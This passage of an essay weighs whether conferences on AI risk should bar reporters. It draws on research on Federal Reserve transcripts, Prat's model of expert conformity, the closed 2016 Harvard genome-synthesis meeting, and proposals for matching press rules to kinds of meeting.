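Pariser also reported that the first person to ask a question after Clark's talk about creatures in the dark wanted to know why, if Clark was so afraid, he was building the company and its monsters. Clark answered that Anthropic wanted to understand the dangers and make them public so that governments would act. He acknowledged that this could soon conflict with the company's survival, because disclosing harms might expose it to lawsuits, and he tentatively suggested some legal protection for companies that do so. Clark could publish his speech himself at any time, but the hardest question and his answer became public through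 someone else in the audience.

### The institute's change of approach

The Future of Life Institute, which kept reporters out of its 2015 conference, has since sought much more public attention. In 2017 it released the film about killer drones with Stuart Russell, and in March 2023 it published the open letter calling for a pause. Its staff have also taken part in The Curve, a conference that invites reporters. Hamza Chaudhry spoke there in 2025 about how hostile states or groups might use chatbots as weapons, and he was listed as a speaker again in 2026.

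The change is smaller than it looks, because the institute was already publishing an open letter in 2015. Its requests to readers changed more. In the first letter it asked for research, which scientists could do and donors could fund without much public pressure. In the second it asked competing companies to stop doing something profitable, and a private conversation with their scientists was unlikely to achieve that. An organisation can reasonably keep its deliberations private and still seek publicity when it wants something done.

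The campaigning is harder to reconcile with Tegmark's complaint about alarming headlines. A film in which drones hunt down students is at least as frightening as most of the articles he objected to, and the institute chose the scenes itself. But Tegmark objected to coverage that misstates what people think, and a campaign can be frightening without doing that.

### The rules compared

For Bletchley Park and Dumfries House, the third column gives the aim of the meeting, not a reason for limiting the press.

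| Meeting | Rule for reporters | Reason or aim | Public output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | No access; guests could share a statement only with the speaker's permission | "Candid and constructive discussions" | Open letter, research priorities, guest list, slides from 13 talks |
| Dumfries House, September 2026 | No access to the discussion; the palace published the King's speech | To consider shared principles for AI | The speech; ten principles in December |
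| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A separate media centre; no access to the roundtables | To agree on the risks of advanced AI | Declaration, chairs' livestream and written summaries |
| FAR.AI workshop, November 2025 | Journalists only; on background unless the speaker chose otherwise | To give journalists accurate information and better access to experts | Summaries of the talks with speakers' names; a promise of some recordings |
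| The Curve, October 2026 | Access by application, with a press badge by default; terms vary by session | Real conversation; a Chatham House track for views beyond speakers' public positions | A promise of videos of some sessions |

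## Whether closing a meeting to reporters is worth its cost

An organiser who bars reporters usually assumes that guests will speak more frankly without them, that frankness will improve the discussion, and that the improvement outweighs what people outside the room lose. Researchers have tested the first two assumptions mostly on central bankers, who are an imperfect guide to AI researchers. Whether the third holds depends heavily on the meeting's purpose.

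### Whether people speak more frankly in private

The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret, and James Madison thought this let delegates change their minds. He said that delegates who had taken a position in public would have felt bound to stick to it, but in secret "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" after he stopped believing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) quotes the remark in a review of the arguments for and against public debate.

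An audience also changes the reasons people give. The political theorist Simone Chambers argues that people in private can offer narrow or selfish reasons that they would never give in public. Publicity pushes them towards reasons that everyone could accept, but also towards shallow ones that please a crowd. In private, Dana Ortiz, the invented researcher at Northlake AI, might say that her company can't delay a release because a competitor would take its customers. On stage, she might say that a delay would deprive patients of new medicines. Her colleagues need to discuss the first reason, even though the second sounds better.

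Jon Elster, another political theorist, thinks this pressure is mostly good. Audiences dislike open self-interest, so speakers hide it behind impartial arguments. They then look opportunistic if they drop an argument when it no longer suits them, and some come to believe what they have been saying. Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". He and Madison describe the same pressure to be consistent, which is useful when a company has promised to stop training a model that fails a safety test but harmful when a researcher has made a bad prediction and should abandon it.

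Some evidence contradicts Elster. Daniel Naurin studied industry lobbyists in the European Union and found that they already appealed to the public interest in private. Bringing them into public view risked making them talk more about their own interests. Nina Eliasoph similarly noticed that activists spoke more about justice among themselves than in front of an audience.

Jacob Coxon claimed that many AI executives and senior researchers express fear in private and try to sound sensible in the press. If he is right, people in the industry speak more frankly without reporters. But the public would probably learn more from the private remarks than from the published ones, so greater frankness in a closed meeting also means that the public misses more.

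### Why a watched expert may hide a useful opinion

Experts may also hold back in public because an unusual opinion makes them look incompetent. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows how this can happen even when the opinion is useful. A simplified version of its model has 200 testers, each of whom examines a different AI system. Everyone knows that 30% of such systems are dangerous. Half the testers are able and always right, while the other half give verdicts as random as a coin toss. Nobody, including the testers, knows who is which.

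1. Suppose all the testers report what they find. The able ones give 30 warnings and 70 reassurances, and the others give 50 of each.
2. Able testers therefore account for 30 of the 80 warnings (38%) and 70 of the 120 reassurances (58%). Anyone who gives a warning looks less able than someone who doesn't.
3. A tester who finds a danger, and cares only about reputation, does better to report that the system is safe.
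4. The public loses the warnings, which were worth having. Of the 80, 45 would have been correct, so a warning should raise the estimated chance of danger from 30% to 56%. And if every tester gives a reassurance, the public can't tell who is able either.

The result changes if the public later learns which systems were dangerous. A tester who was wrong must be one of the coin-tossers, while one who was right has a two-in-three chance of being able. A tester whose test found a danger has a 56% chance of being right if they give a warning and a 44% chance if they give reassurance, so reporting honestly now gives them a better chance of being judged able. Prat distinguishes between seeing what an expert recommended, which can encourage conformity, and seeing how things turned out.

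News from a meeting on existential risk is mostly about who said what. Readers can learn within hours who gave a warning, but they may wait decades to find out whether it was justified.

Publicity can also make experts exaggerate. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) reviews models in which experts who know how good they are take unexpected positions to look clever or confident, while those unsure of their ability tend to conform. Exaggeration is closer than conformity to what Tegmark complained about, but in these models it comes from the experts themselves, not from a reporter's choice of quotes.

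### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts show

The best evidence comes from an accident at the US Federal Reserve. Since the 1970s, its staff had taped the meetings of the committee that sets interest rates to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed, most members discovered that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings.

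Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He was partly right. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared discussions before and after the discovery and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman.

Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 members who were serving when the change happened, over the eight years around it. They separated the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, from the discussion of interest rates, in which members react to the chairman's proposal.

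| Average change per member after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words spoken | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

Members gave longer speeches with more figures and asked each other fewer questions about interest rates. These averages are not conclusive, because the economy also changed and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions.

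Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with experienced ones, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. After the change, newcomers brought more figures and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy than experienced members did. In the discussion of interest rates, newcomers spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent. Publicity seems to have made them better prepared but more conformist.

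To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues discussed. Newcomers gained influence, especially over Greenspan, which suggests that their remarks had become more informative. The researchers concluded that better preparation was at least as important as conformity. That conclusion is reasonable, but influence over topics doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

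Some private discussion took place regardless of the rule. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that early in his term Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) tested the same worry in a laboratory. Committee members received private information of varying accuracy, discussed it and voted, under three levels of transparency. Transparency made the groups worse at combining what their members knew, both in the discussion and the vote.

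But *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* also found that transparency made errors less likely when keeping the status quo was the right choice. The title of an earlier version added "And Why That May Be A Good Thing". Transparency can therefore be worth having if a wrong change would do enough harm. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model may be in that position, since its status quo is not to release it.

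### How a conference differs from a committee

None of this research tests the effect of having reporters in the room. The Fed's meetings were closed to the press both before and after 1993, but after 1993 members knew that a nearly complete transcript would be published five years later. A reporter at a conference may instead publish a single sentence the same afternoon. That could frighten speakers more, because the quote appears sooner and without its context, or less, because most remarks are never published.

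A committee also has to reach one decision, which may be worse if a member keeps quiet. A research conference usually decides nothing, and someone who says little there can publish an objection later, so conformity should do less harm at a conference than on a committee.

A doctoral student who hopes to work at Anthropic may hesitate to criticise its safety tests in front of its staff, and barring reporters from the conference won't change that. Junior researchers may find potential employers more intimidating than the press.

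An organiser could test the effect of reporters directly. At a conference with 20 discussion groups, all under the Chatham House Rule, a journalist could join ten groups chosen at random. Participants would record their opinions in confidence before and after the discussion. If people changed their minds more often in the groups without a journalist, keeping reporters out would have had an effect beyond that of the promise of anonymity.

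### The closed meeting at Harvard

On 10 May 2016 more than 130 scientists, business people, ethicists and officials met at Harvard Medical School to discuss a project to build a complete human genome from chemicals within ten years. The genome would go into laboratory cells, not into a person. The organisers, Boeke, Church and colleagues, say in *HGP-write* (2016) that they had planned to invite reporters and stream live video, but a journal was reviewing their paper on the project and its rules limited what they could discuss in public.

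The Conversation's *What does it mean for researchers, journalists and the public* reports that the journal wanted more on the ethical, social and legal questions, and that news of the delay came only days before the meeting. Dozens of guests were already travelling, so the organisers went ahead, but they kept most journalists out and asked guests to postpone public discussion.

They gave the guests a different reason. An attendee's account, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Field Note Excerpt I*, reproduces a message saying that the organisers had "intentionally" not invited the media, so that everyone could "speak freely and candidly without concerns about being misquoted or misinterpreted". This is the usual reason for closing a meeting, but here it looks like an afterthought, because the organisers had not originally planned to exclude reporters. They also filmed the whole meeting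 and later released the video, so the guests' remarks did not stay private.

Boston Magazine's *Harvard Held a Closed Meeting on Genome Synthesis* (2016) reported that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy posted part of the invitation on Twitter the day before the meeting. "If you need secrecy to discuss your proposed research," he wrote, "you are doing something wrong." Endy did not oppose the technology, and he and George Church, one of the organisers, had co-founded a company that made synthetic DNA.

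Besides objecting to the absence of reporters, Endy and the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth argued in *Should We Synthesize a Human Genome?* (2016) that people should discuss whether the project was right before they discussed how to do it. They wrote that most of the participants stood to gain if it went ahead, and they wanted theologians, philosophers and long-standing critics of synthetic biology to take part from the beginning.

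Admitting journalists would have answered only part of this objection, because a reporter can tell readers that critics are missing from the programme but can't add them to it. The organisers did hold a session on whether the project was wise. According to their published summary, participants disagreed about how useful the project would be and whether it was ethical. If reporters had attended, they could have described scientists arguing about whether to proceed.

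Some articles about the closed Harvard meeting on synthetic human genomes carried pictures from *Blade Runner*, and one blogger compared the gathering to a meeting of "Bond villains". Marcy Darnovsky, who runs a group that campaigns on genetic technology, called it "a new low in scientific accountability" in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Behind Closed Doors*. But Achenbach (2016), in *Secret Harvard meeting on synthetic human genomes incites ethics debate*, told Washington Post readers that nobody was proposing to make synthetic human beings.

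The organisers' explanation about the journal was probably true, but they still had a choice. Gizmodo pointed out that reporters often read scientific papers under embargo, so they are used to keeping quiet until an agreed date. Church himself later said of the decision, "I'm not sure that was the best idea."

Closing the meeting clearly didn't protect the scientists from misinterpretation, and it gave their critics a second thing to object to. Coverage of an open meeting on the same subject might have used Frankenstein pictures too.

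### What people outside the room lose

The loss is greatest when experts discuss a risk that other people will bear. Suppose Northlake AI persuades experts at a closed meeting that its new model can't help terrorists make a weapon. The public would learn the conclusion but not whether anyone had asked about the weakest test behind it. Researchers who weren't invited might know of a flaw in that test but have no chance to point it out.

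Closing a meeting also leaves the choice of quotes to guests who leak or brief the press, as Alexandra van Huffelen did at Bletchley Park. Reporters who weren't present find it hard to check what these guests say.

Scholars disagree about how to weigh these losses against better discussion. Drawing on Belgium's constitutional negotiations of 2010 and 2011, Pitseys accepts in *Por que o ideal deliberativo justifica a publicidade* that publicity can damage a debate, but argues that nobody can prove the damage is worse than what happens behind closed doors. *Secret Government* (2021) defends private debate among legislators, but only if someone outside can hold them to account and a suitable procedure determines who takes part. A private AI conference usually meets neither condition, because the organisers choose the guests and don't have to justify their choices to the public.

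### Alternatives to keeping reporters out

Elster recommends that when an assembly writes a constitution, its committees meet in private, where members can talk seriously, and the full assembly meet in public, so that any deal has to survive scrutiny. He thinks complete secrecy encourages factions to trade favours and complete publicity encourages grandstanding.

The Curve, the Berkeley conference that admits journalists, has a looser mix of rules, and its guests still seem to have talked openly. In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, Sabrina Ross of Meta wrote that people who fear AI and people who expect great benefits from it often start from the same facts. She thought they differed mainly over pace, control and trust. The organisers collected these comments from people who had enjoyed the event, so they are weak evidence that the discussion was good, but they do suggest that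 opponents can find common ground with reporters present.

The policy writer Anton Leicht described a possible bargain that dominated many private conversations at the 2025 conference. People worried about safety would get federal rules for the most advanced models, and people who wanted faster progress would get a federal law overriding state AI laws. Leicht writes in *A Coalition For The Future* that few of the people he spoke to would have refused such a deal, but that each side feared the other would cheat. Private conversations are a good place to explore this kind of deal but a bad place to settle it, because residents of the affected states have no part in them.

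Organisers can also publish a full record later. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015) report that, at the time, the Fed released transcripts after five years, the Bank of England released minutes soon after each meeting but no transcripts, and the European Central Bank withheld its minutes for 30 years. Five years is too long for AI, since the systems under discussion would be obsolete by then. A delay of a few weeks would give speakers time to correct factual mistakes, such as Colonel Hamilton's story about the drone, before anyone published them. It wouldn't remove the pressure to conform, because members of the Fed's committee changed how they spoke even with a delay of five years.

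A summary of disagreements is easier to produce and read than a transcript. The Harvard summary lists questions that participants couldn't answer, including whether scientists should synthesise other species' genomes first. It would have been more useful with numbers. For each disputed claim, an organiser could hold an anonymous vote and publish the result, along with the best argument on each side and the evidence that would change people's minds. This would give journalists material for weight-of-evidence reporting. One person from each side should approve the text, because organisers may be tempted to make a disagreement sound like a consensus.

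Training for reporters, such as FAR.AI's workshop in Washington, can prevent mistakes caused by not understanding the subject. It helps most with technical matters, such as the difference between a stress test and normal use. It won't do much about headlines, which reporters usually don't write, or about opinion columns such as Casey Newton's.

### Paying for better journalism

Donors can also pay reporters to cover AI. A journalist with a grant has time to read the research, interview people who aren't famous, and go back a year later to see whether a company kept its promises. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which helped run the Washington workshop, supports reporting on the subject.

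One objection is that a donor who pays for AI safety research may also be paying for the coverage of it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt already complains that reporters don't explain who funds the people giving warnings, and a grant to the reporter would make that omission worse. Donors can influence coverage without interfering, because a freelancer can guess which articles will help win the next grant.

Funders of journalism usually answer that editors keep full control, and that donors neither choose the stories nor see them before publication. This addresses direct interference, but not the choice of whom to fund. A donor who thinks the press underrates rapid progress in AI may want to support only journalists who agree. That would be a mistake, because sceptical reporters also find real faults, such as products that don't work as advertised. Funders would have a better answer if they chose reporters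 for their record of accuracy, included some sceptics and required every article to name its funders.

### Which terms suit which meeting

| Kind of meeting | Suitable terms | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop on unfinished technical research | Closed, with papers published later | People need to try out bad ideas, and outsiders lose little |
| Discussion of a security flaw or dangerous ability | Closed, with a report to a regulator | Publishing the details could help attackers |
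| Talks between companies and critics about common rules | Private sessions, then a public draft with dissents before anyone adopts it | Negotiators need room to make offers, but the rules affect everyone |
| Decision on whether to begin controversial research | Open from the start, with critics on the programme | The public has a claim to be heard before insiders commit themselves |
| Large conference on the future of AI | Mixed sessions, with recordings of the main talks | Most speakers want an audience, and a few need privacy |
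| Briefing on a difficult technical subject | Reporters invited, on background unless the speaker agrees to be named | Reporters can ask basic questions, and speakers can answer informally |

Many meetings fit more than one row. A workshop on testing methods can become a negotiation when a company asks the others to endorse its test as an industry standard. The organiser should then move that discussion to a session with a public record.

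Whatever the terms, organisers should announce them in advance, along with the agenda, the sponsors and the reason for any closed session. At Harvard, the guests and the public heard different explanations, and suspicious outsiders had little reason to accept either.
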